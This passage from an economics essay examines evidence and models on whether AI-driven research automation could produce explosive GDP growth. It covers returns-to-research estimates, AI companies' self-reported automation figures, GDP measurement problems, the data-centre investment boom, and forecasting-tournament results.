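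AI's effect is easier to find in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI appeared, productivity in that sector, which includes software, telecoms, publishing and film, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. This fits what the two software studies found, but it could also reflect soaring sales at the sector's AI companies, which raise its output per hour even if their customers gain nothing. The sector accounts for only about a twentieth of the US economy, so if its productivity grew six points a year faster than usual, national productivity growth would rise by about 0.3 points.

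Korinek and colleagues' estimates imply that AI had added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth by mid-2026. An effect that small would be hard to see, because measured TFP growth changed by 0.7 points between 2024 and 2025.

In the BLS figures, workers' share of output in the sector fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The BLS defines this share differently from the growth-accounting figures, which put it at about 0.6.) A falling labour share would fit the forecasts of much faster growth, but the share also falls whenever prices rise faster than firms' labour costs per unit of output, as they did that quarter, so the record low doesn't show that machines are taking over work.

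Federal Reserve officials see all of these figures and still disagree about what comes next. The vice chair, Philip Jefferson, expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. The chairman, Kevin Warsh, is more optimistic than many of his colleagues, according to Rugaber (2026), *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact, steers clear of its inflation*. Warsh told a conference in November 2026 that growth could stay well above its long-run average if AI speeds up the generation of ideas. Faster research would take years to show up in productivity, so the 2026 figures don't help much in judging whether he is right.

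## Whether automated research would speed up the whole economy

Warsh's hope that AI will speed up the generation of ideas depends on the idea loop, in which AI does research that improves technology and AI itself, and the better AI then does more research. People who forecast very fast growth usually expect the loop to start in AI companies, whose researchers already use AI heavily. To speed up the whole economy, the loop has to sustain itself within AI research, and the gains then have to spread to medicine, construction, farming and every other industry.

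### The returns to research

Economists usually write the yearly growth rate of a technology as

$$g_A = \delta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where *A* is the level of the technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if every extra researcher adds as much as the last, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly problems get harder as people solve the easy ones.

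If the technology grows at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of the technology. Rearranging gives the returns ratio:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth of technology}}{\text{growth of research effort}}$$

If the ratio is 0.5, each doubling of research effort brings half a doubling of the technology. While people do the research, the ratio only determines how fast the number of researchers must grow to keep progress steady.

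The loop changes this because it makes *R* depend on *A*. If AI does all the research on its own software, and software that is 1 percent more efficient lets the same chips run 1 percent more AI researchers, then *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. As the technology improves, the growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

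For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The second doubling starts with twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 24 months if it needs four times as much work as the first, and 8.5 months if it needs 1.41 times as much.

| Returns ratio | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for doublings 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |
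| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.07 | 1.91 times | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5, 10 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |

At a ratio of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into three and a half years. A real loop would hit a limit first, such as a shortage of chips or data. At 1.07 the equation also gives infinite progress eventually, but only after more than 22 years, and the first ten doublings take about eight years instead of the ten they would take at a constant pace. In practice, a ratio slightly above 1 is therefore much more like one slightly below 1 than like a ratio of 2.

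### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth has not sped up.

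Chip density grew about 35 percent a year while the research effort behind it grew about 7 percent, a ratio of about 5. For the whole economy, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and research effort a little over 4 percent, a ratio of roughly 0.3. The high ratio for chips never led to runaway progress because people designed the chips, and a better chip does not produce more engineers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published estimates for AI software and adds a new one.

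| Field | Central estimate of the ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli's figure compares software efficiency, which has risen about 2.5-fold a year, with the number of research staff at the leading AI companies, which has risen about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is an average of four measurements that differ widely. The lowest comes from a study that retrained old models to separate improvements that work at any scale from those that help only in ever larger training runs. Improvements that work at any scale made AI only 2.6 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023. If a loop running on a fixed supply of chips could use only those improvements,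 the ratio would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade almost immediately. Counting the computing power that companies use for experiments as research effort also lowers Tadepalli's central estimate, from 1.07 to 0.8.

### When AI does only part of the research

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

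Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, instead divides AI research into many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. AI can become capable of a larger share of the tasks, or it can become more efficient, doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. If only efficiency improves, human researchers still limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks without adding any AI researchers. Progress sustains itself, with no extra chips or staff, only if the returns ratio is above 1 for both.

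The 1.07 in the table is the ratio for efficiency. To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. That gives a capability ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold. But the estimate of task lengths relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are easy in Acemoglu's sense.

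Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. In 49 percent of the draws, both ratios exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs only cover the range of published evidence. Almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome came from uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be one of the largest obstacles.

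*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in one field as helping research in others. In a simple case, the number of AI researchers depends on both software and chips. If 1 percent more research brings 0.6 percent better software and 0.6 percent better chips, the number of AI researchers rises by about 1.2 percent. That is more than the initial 1 percent, so the loop sustains itself, even though neither field improves by more than 1 percent.

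Their model adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold at 13 percent if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector. Chips help explain why the threshold is so low. Their ratio is about 5, so automating a fifth of chip research would be enough to sustain a loop by itself, provided AI's work and people's work substitute for each other fairly easily.

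According to the summary, the threshold depends only on labour's share of the economy, the diminishing returns in technology sectors and the share of tasks automated. It doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution, so the 13 percent probably describes an economy in which slow tasks don't hold back fast ones. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation keeps advancing fast enough, so the speed of later automation matters as much as the threshold. Research advances can also take time to raise output, since a better chip design, for example, does so only after somebody has built a factory to make it.

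### The loop in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude, the company's AI model, writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before early 2025, and that each person now produces eight times as much code. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. To get that figure, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far Claude had taken over each one. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

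Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is about what the weak-link argument predicts. In Tadepalli's model, even if Claude did 26 percent of research tasks on its own, for free and in unlimited quantities, research capacity could rise at most 2.2-fold. With the lower elasticity that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the limit is about 1.5-fold.

OpenAI is also spending much more on AI for its own researchers. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of the median researcher's AI use rises from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars by late August.

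AI can progress quickly even if its self-improvement does not sustain itself, for instance because companies are buying more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with how quickly research gets harder. Self-improvement sustains itself when the number is above 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

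Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close the loop is to that point. (Cunningham also collected the fourteen growth forecasts.) They measure AI capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. Progress then sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

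They put the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, so the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive.

Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent more productivity per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

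The numbers behind this conclusion could easily be wrong by enough to change it. One cited estimate has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 percent a point, which the fourfold survey figure would pass. On the other hand, research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

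Spending can also be used to check whether the loop would sustain itself. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the share spent on running AI researchers indicates how much those researchers contribute at the margin. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, the loop would sustain itself only if that share were at least half. They think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, although no company publishes it. This supports their conclusion without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity.

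An average since early 2025 is also a poor guide to the next model. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reported that two co-authors do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". But the paper gives reasons why an acceleration might be brief. If software already uses half of a chip's potential, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency.

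### From AI research to other industries

Even a runaway loop in AI research might not raise GDP growth much. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. AI improves most easily where a computer can check the answer at once, as in programming, mathematics and games. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near future, and that there could be breakthroughs in mathematics while progress in messier fields is slow.

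The AI industry is too small to lift growth much by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are about 0.4 percent of US GDP, so doubling what they produce with the same resources would add roughly that much to GDP. Large gains would have to come from other industries using better AI, which depends on how fast they adopt it, or from AI doing research in other fields.

Optimists answer that automated researchers would work in every field, since copies of the same system could study batteries, crops and building materials. AI companies could also run a very large number of copies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

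The table gives rough estimates, from the research equation, of average yearly TFP growth over the next ten years if AI suddenly supplied every field with 10 or 100 times as much thinking. The estimates use the economy-wide returns ratio of 0.3 and start from TFP growth of 1.2 percent, with research effort that would otherwise have grown 4 percent a year. They also assume that firms use every discovery immediately.

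| What limits research | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Only that ideas get harder to find | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Researchers also duplicate work (λ = 0.5) | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Experiments are half of research and hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | 1.9% | 2.1% |

Once investment catches up, TFP growth of 5.5 percent a year would raise output per worker by about 9 percent a year, and TFP growth of 1.9 percent would raise it by about 3 percent. The same number of automated researchers can lead to a forecast of either moderate or explosive growth, depending on what else research needs.

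The middle row is about how well researchers can divide up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only if they can split a problem into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The article calls this assumption implausible but still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, probably later than those models suggest.

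Physical experiments are the main reason to take the bottom row seriously. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, no matter who designed it. New drugs usually spend most of a decade in human trials, and about nine in ten drugs that enter these trials fail. If inventing a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, inventing it instantly would shorten the process by only a third.

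AI can still make the trials more productive. If better predictions raised the success rate from one drug in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. In the bottom row of the table, doubling what each experiment yields would raise TFP growth from 1.9 to 3.0 percent with 10 times as much thinking, and from 2.1 to 3.3 percent with 100 times as much. Trials can also go faster. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year from genetic sequence to authorisation, because governments paid companies to overlap the trial stages and because infections were common enough to give quick answers. That speed would be hard to repeat for a disease that progresses slowly, like Alzheimer's.

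Construction may be harder to speed up. By official measures, output per American construction worker is lower than in 1970, despite half a century of better materials and design software. A new design for a house or power station still needs land, permits and a crew. Similar constraints affect AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

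The severity of these limits probably varies a lot between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the weak-link models) proposes linking tests of AI to the opportunities for faster progress in each field. Until somebody does that, the bottom row's assumption that experiments are half of research is a guess. The share is presumably far smaller in mathematics than in medicine, and it could fall as AI gets better at simulation or as robots take over laboratory work. Moll and Imas doubt that automated research will make technology improve explosively within 15 years, so their argument requires the physical steps to stay slow only for that long.

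Faster research could also enlarge the economy, which would in turn allow more research, as in Davidson and colleagues' model. Suppose AI does all research, and the number of AI researchers grows in line with output. A 1 percent rise in output then brings 1 percent more research, which raises technology by 0.3 percent. With labour's share of costs at 0.6, the long-run growth formula implies that output rises by another 0.5 percent. Each round adds half as much as the last, so the total gain levels off at twice the original.

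If machines also took over so much production that labour's share fell below 0.3, each round of growth would be larger than the last and growth would explode. Automated research would then add to the accumulation loop, which would have dramatic effects by itself, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). In this calculation, automated researchers could not cause explosive growth while people still did most of the other work, unless diminishing returns to research set in much more slowly than they have in the past.

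## What GDP counts and what it misses

Faster research would affect GDP growth through what people, firms and governments buy, with each product weighted by how much they spend on it. AI could therefore improve enormously while GDP growth stayed modest. A rush to build data centres, on the other hand, raises GDP before AI has made anyone more productive.

### How the growth rate is built

Real GDP growth is the same weighted average that produces Baumol's cost disease. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of spending that goes on good *i* and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the growth rate of its output, then

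$$g = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

Suppose a sector takes 5 percent of spending and doubles its output in a year, while everything else stays the same. It adds 5 percentage points (0.05 × 100) to growth. If its prices also fall by about 90 percent, buyers get twice as much for a fifth of the money. The sector's share of spending then drops to 1 percent, so the next doubling adds only 1 point.

BEA's formula gives smaller numbers because it calculates growth once with prices from the start of the period and once with prices from the end, multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root. In the example, the first doubling adds 2.7 points and the second about 0.75. BEA then links each period's result to the next, which economists call chain-weighting. The table shows what a doubling adds under this formula if the sector's share of spending doesn't change.

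| Share of spending | Points that a doubling adds to growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 50% | 41 |

If the sector in the example doubles its output every year for ten years, and its share stays at 1 percent after the first year, its output grows to 1,024 times the starting level while chain-weighted GDP rises by about 10 percent. If BEA used the first year's prices throughout, it would report that the economy had grown to 52 times its original size.

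The smaller figure is more sensible. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At today's prices that much juice would dwarf the rest of the economy, but people on the beach would simply have free juice. (Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI.)

A product's share of GDP doesn't always fall when its price does. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from 37 billion dollars in 2023 to 219 billion in 2025, about 0.7 percent of GDP, even though the price of a given level of AI performance fell by 94 percent a year.

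They expect AI's effect on GDP to grow if it starts to replace workers. Customers now compare each model with last year's, but they would compare an AI bookkeeper with a human one. Its maker could win their business by charging slightly less than a bookkeeper's wage, and the AI's work would then count for almost as much in GDP as the person's did. The price could stay that high only while chips are scarce or AI companies face little competition. Otherwise it would fall towards the cost of running the model, and the work would count for less in GDP.

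### Quality, inputs and free services

Statisticians have to judge how much better this year's product is than last year's to separate price from quantity. Conversable Economist (2026) explains that, in the US consumer price index, the price of a computer with the features of a standard 2005 machine had fallen by three quarters by 2018. Few people paid three quarters less for a computer, because few still wanted one with 2005 features.

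Korinek and McKelvey apply the same idea to AI. They sorted the models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace, into bands by test performance and tracked the lowest price in each band. That price fell 97 percent a year, but answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the effective fall to 94 percent. By official standards, even a fall of 20 to 30 percent a year is exceptional.

With this adjustment, American AI output grew about 24-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. If all of the improvement had reached the final goods and services that GDP counts, GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The true effects are probably far below these upper bounds, because better test scores don't make a letter to the bank 24 times as useful. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that the error changes the headline figures much today. Economists who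 looked for growth that the statistics had missed during the internet era found some, but too little to explain the productivity slowdown.

Much of the AI that firms buy never enters GDP directly. GDP leaves out inputs to avoid counting steel once by itself and again as part of a car. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption when a person buys it and as an input when a car maker buys it for its staff. The car maker's subscription raises GDP only if the firm makes more or better cars, or needs fewer workers and those workers produce something elsewhere. If statisticians misjudge the quality of an input, they credit productivity to the wrong industry, but the national total stays about right.

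Nobody has good data on how AI sales divide between final users and businesses that use AI as an input. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, assume that final users buy a large share, while Korinek and McKelvey say that most AI production counts as an input.

Free services barely show up in GDP. In August 2025, 55 percent of people in the United States used generative AI (Rubinton and Patro, 2026, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*). But bank data suggest that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for it, typically 20 to 30 dollars a month (Knightley, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have developed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) to measure this missing value. They ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a period, and treat the answer as its value.

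By a rough calculation, if 150 million Americans would each want 100 dollars a month to give up AI, their benefit from it would be 180 billion dollars a year, or 0.6 percent of GDP. If that benefit had built up over three years, it would have added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. To add 2 points a year, each person would have to value AI at about 1,000 dollars a month.

GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. Trammell gives the example of cooking, which counts in a restaurant but not in a family kitchen. If someone prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, GDP falls by $300 until they spend the money on something else and the accountant finds other work. Software that a firm writes for itself counts, but BEA values it mainly by what it cost to write. If AI halves that cost, the measured value can fall even though the program is just as useful.

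### New goods that lower growth

Trammell thinks better surveys could in principle fix most of these gaps, but he describes a deeper problem. Imagine an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1 percent a year. Growth is now a weighted average of 5 and 1 percent. As people get enough to eat, they spend more of their money on music, and growth falls towards 1 percent. They have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well, yet the economy grows more slowly than it would if string quartets were banned.

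In a more extreme version, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes, because people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Something like this has happened to old books. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are free and unlimited, so readers spend their money on new books instead.

If AI invents new goods quickly, an economy could automate everything while its measured GDP growth stayed ordinary. Trammell takes this possibility seriously, but he also finds the accumulation loop a powerful argument for faster growth. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth will peak at more than ten times today's rate, and a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or human contact, will keep it below that. His estimates are for the long run after AI can do all or nearly all work, so they are of little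 use for predicting growth over the next 15 years.

### Data centres and imported chips

American companies import much of the equipment for data centres, so building them adds less to GDP than it costs. The table shows how many percentage points the spending added to annualised US growth after subtracting imports. The first three figures cover all investment in information technology. The other two cover spending on AI and come from a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

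| Quarter | Points added to growth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q2 2025 | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q3 2025 | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| Q4 2025 | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| Q1 2026 | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |

The average is about 0.4 points. Before subtracting imports, the figure was more than 1 point in the first quarter of 2025, 0.75 in the fourth, and about 1.2 in the first quarter of 2026. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimates that technology investment accounted for 44 to 50 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 before subtracting imports, and 36 percent after. He estimates that AI contributed about a third of growth, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points.

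Some published estimates are much further apart. Gizmodo reports that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information technology investment, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero". Furman's figure does not subtract imports.

Shares of growth are also misleading when growth is low. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart showing that the economy grew 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, so a contribution of 0.14 percentage points was about 70 percent of growth. The same contribution would have been about 3 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew 4.3 percent.

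Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an analyst firm's estimate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 percentage points off US GDP growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. But the 1.5 points leave out what the same equipment adds to GDP when it is counted as investment.

Even the net figures probably overstate what the boom has added, because the builders and money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Knightley finds that other business investment shrank year on year for six quarters in a row. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* mentions reports that data centres are drawing construction workers away from other projects.

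Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend the same record sum next year, it will add nothing to growth. Sales of computing services from the data centres may then add to growth instead. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of advanced AI chips costs about 4.5 million dollars to install and 0.2 million a year to run, and rents for 6.6 to 10.1 million a year. A fully used data centre could therefore sell as much in a year as it cost to build, though only sales to final users would count directly in GDP.

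GDP doesn't subtract the value that equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete, so replacing an obsolete chip counts as new output. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues expect the boom to add much less to the country's net income than to GDP.

### Who would buy the output?

Martin Ford worries that falling wages would leave too few customers for what AI produces. For example, in an invented economy that produces 100, workers earn 60 and spend 95 percent of it, and owners of capital earn 40 and spend half. Consumption is 57 + 20, or 77, and firms and the government buy the other 23. AI then raises what the economy can produce to 120, but wages fall to 40 and owners receive 80. Consumption is now 38 + 40, or 78, which leaves 42 for others to buy, up from 23.

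Firms could buy it by investing, which would take 35 percent of output instead of 23. The accumulation loop needs a saving rate of about that size for very fast growth, so one side's forecast depends on the same savings that worry the other side. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, output grows rapidly even though wages collapse, because what people save becomes new machines. The model shows that growth and falling wages can go together if investors keep building, but it can't show that investors would want to.

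If investment and government purchases stayed at 23, firms could not sell everything they produced. They would cut production, incomes would fall, and people would spend less, until output fell to about 66. A central bank would cut interest rates long before then to encourage borrowing. If the government instead kept output at 120 by taxing owners and paying the money to workers, the tax would take about half of the owners' income.

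The assumption that owners spend less is realistic. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper estimating that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends about 7.5 cents. But the top fifth own so much that their spending still matters. The National Memo estimates that total US wages rose only 0.6 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, yet consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in that quarter, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*.

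According to the Reuters article, most of the spending came from higher-income households whose shares had gained value, and households were saving less. Demand can evidently grow faster than wages for a while, but how long depends partly on share prices, and AI shares had recently fallen.

### Agreeing about the world, disagreeing about GDP

Suppose two forecasters expect AI to make medical care twice as effective within ten years, with the same number of treatments at the same total cost. One expects the Bureau of Economic Analysis to count the better results as higher output, and the other expects it to count only the number of treatments. If health care is a tenth of spending, the first forecaster's GDP growth forecast is about 0.7 percentage points a year higher, even though both expect the same improvement in care.

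Several differences like this could separate forecasts by a percentage point or two, but they can't explain the gap between 2.5 and 30 percent unless people move their spending to new and slow-growing goods on the scale Trammell describes. In that case, two people who agree that robots will do all the work could forecast very different growth rates because they disagree about what people will want to buy.

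Moll and Imas note that GDP may not fully reflect the benefits of AI. Moll's wager is about official GDP per person, so he could win it even if the technologists turned out to be right about AI.

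## Starting beliefs, and why argument has moved few people

US output per person has grown about 2 percent a year, averaged over decades, since about 1870. World output has grown faster and faster over thousands of years. People who reason from the American record need strong evidence before they expect growth of 15 or 30 percent, while those who reason from the world record may see such growth as the continuation of a long trend.

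### Two records of growth

Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived after 1870, and none changed the American growth rate for more than a decade or two. Forecasters who trust this record start with the trend and add something for AI. Moneywise describes a chart by Dallas Fed economists in which GDP per person grows 1.9 percent a year on the old trend and 2.1 percent in a "reasonable" AI scenario.

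The American record contains only one episode of growth above 15 percent a year. BEA's annual figures show real GDP rising 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, when war orders filled idle factories. One such episode in about 155 years suggests a chance of roughly 5 percent in any seven-year period. Most people who use this record would give a lower estimate, because another world war soon after a depression is unlikely.

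The steady 2 percent growth is also fairly recent. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American income per person in 1870 was about 2,400 dollars in 1990 prices. If it had grown 2 percent a year before then, it would have been under 50 dollars in 1670, which is too little to live on. Growth must have sped up at some point, so it could speed up again.

World output has never grown 15 percent in a year, but this is weaker evidence against it happening by 2100 than it looks. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who knows only that an event hasn't happened in the past *n* years would put the chance of it happening in the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With *n* at 155 and 74 years to go until 2100, that is 74/230, or about a third. Forecasters also know other things, such as how long factories take to build, and most start with a much lower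 probability.

The longer record points the other way. Maddison estimated that world output grew 0.3 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.9 percent from 1820 to 1870, 2.1 percent from 1870 to 1913 and about 3 percent in the last decades of the twentieth century. Between the 1600s and the late 1900s, the world economy became roughly 70 times larger and its growth rate rose nearly tenfold. Growth therefore rose roughly with the square root of output. If that continued, the time for growth to rise from *g*<sub>0</sub> to *g*<sub>1</sub> would be

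$$t = \frac{1}{0.5}\left(\frac{1}{g_0} - \frac{1}{g_1}\right)$$

Starting from 3 percent, growth would reach 15 percent in 53 years, or around 2079, and 30 percent seven years later. Anyone who trusted the pattern would think growth will more likely than not reach 15 percent before 2100.

The pattern has already failed once. In 1973, after two decades of world growth at 4.9 percent, the same formula would have predicted 15 percent growth by about 2000. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population in a similar way and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked within the decade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a related mistake about the American economy, which his writing implied would grow at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics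 Revisited*. That growth did not happen.

The old figures are also partly guesswork. Historians agree that growth sped up, but a single jump during the Industrial Revolution would fit the rough data about as well as a smooth curve. If there was only one jump, there is no long-run acceleration to project into the future.

In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson proposed an explanation for both records. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth steadied. AI that could replace workers would restore the link, because extra output could buy more machines. Davidson concluded that there is no good economic reason to rule out explosive growth this century. But his explanation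 also means that the choice between the two records depends on whether AI can replace workers across the economy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological weapons and other large risks, debated in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good reasons. Long-range questions can't be scored for decades, so on those the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers, which gave each side an incentive to understand the other.

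One question was whether world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. Superforecasters and AI experts were further apart on this after four months of debate. Asterisk reports that the median superforecaster's probability fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the median AI expert's started and finished at 25 percent.

The experts' figure is less reliable than it appears. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the tournament forecasts with a survey that the organisers sent to participants afterward. The survey didn't reward accuracy, but far more people answered the growth question in it than in the tournament. The tournament column covers only people who also answered the survey, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

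| Median chance of growth above 15% before 2100 | Tournament | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The 25 percent therefore comes from about five people. The 23 AI experts in the survey gave a median of 5 percent by 2100, close to the superforecasters' median. But the same 23 gave a median of 15 percent for the same event by 2070, which can't be more likely than the event by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100. Many participants probably had no settled view on growth and gave whatever number the wording of the question suggested.

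Their forecasts about AI itself were much closer. The median superforecaster gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2100 that AGI exists, and the median AI expert gave 87 percent. If growth above 15 percent could happen only with AGI, the superforecasters' answers would imply about a 4 percent chance of such growth once AGI exists (2.75/75), and the experts' about 29 percent. These figures are rough, because medians don't divide exactly and there were few experts, but most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues later found the same pattern among economists.

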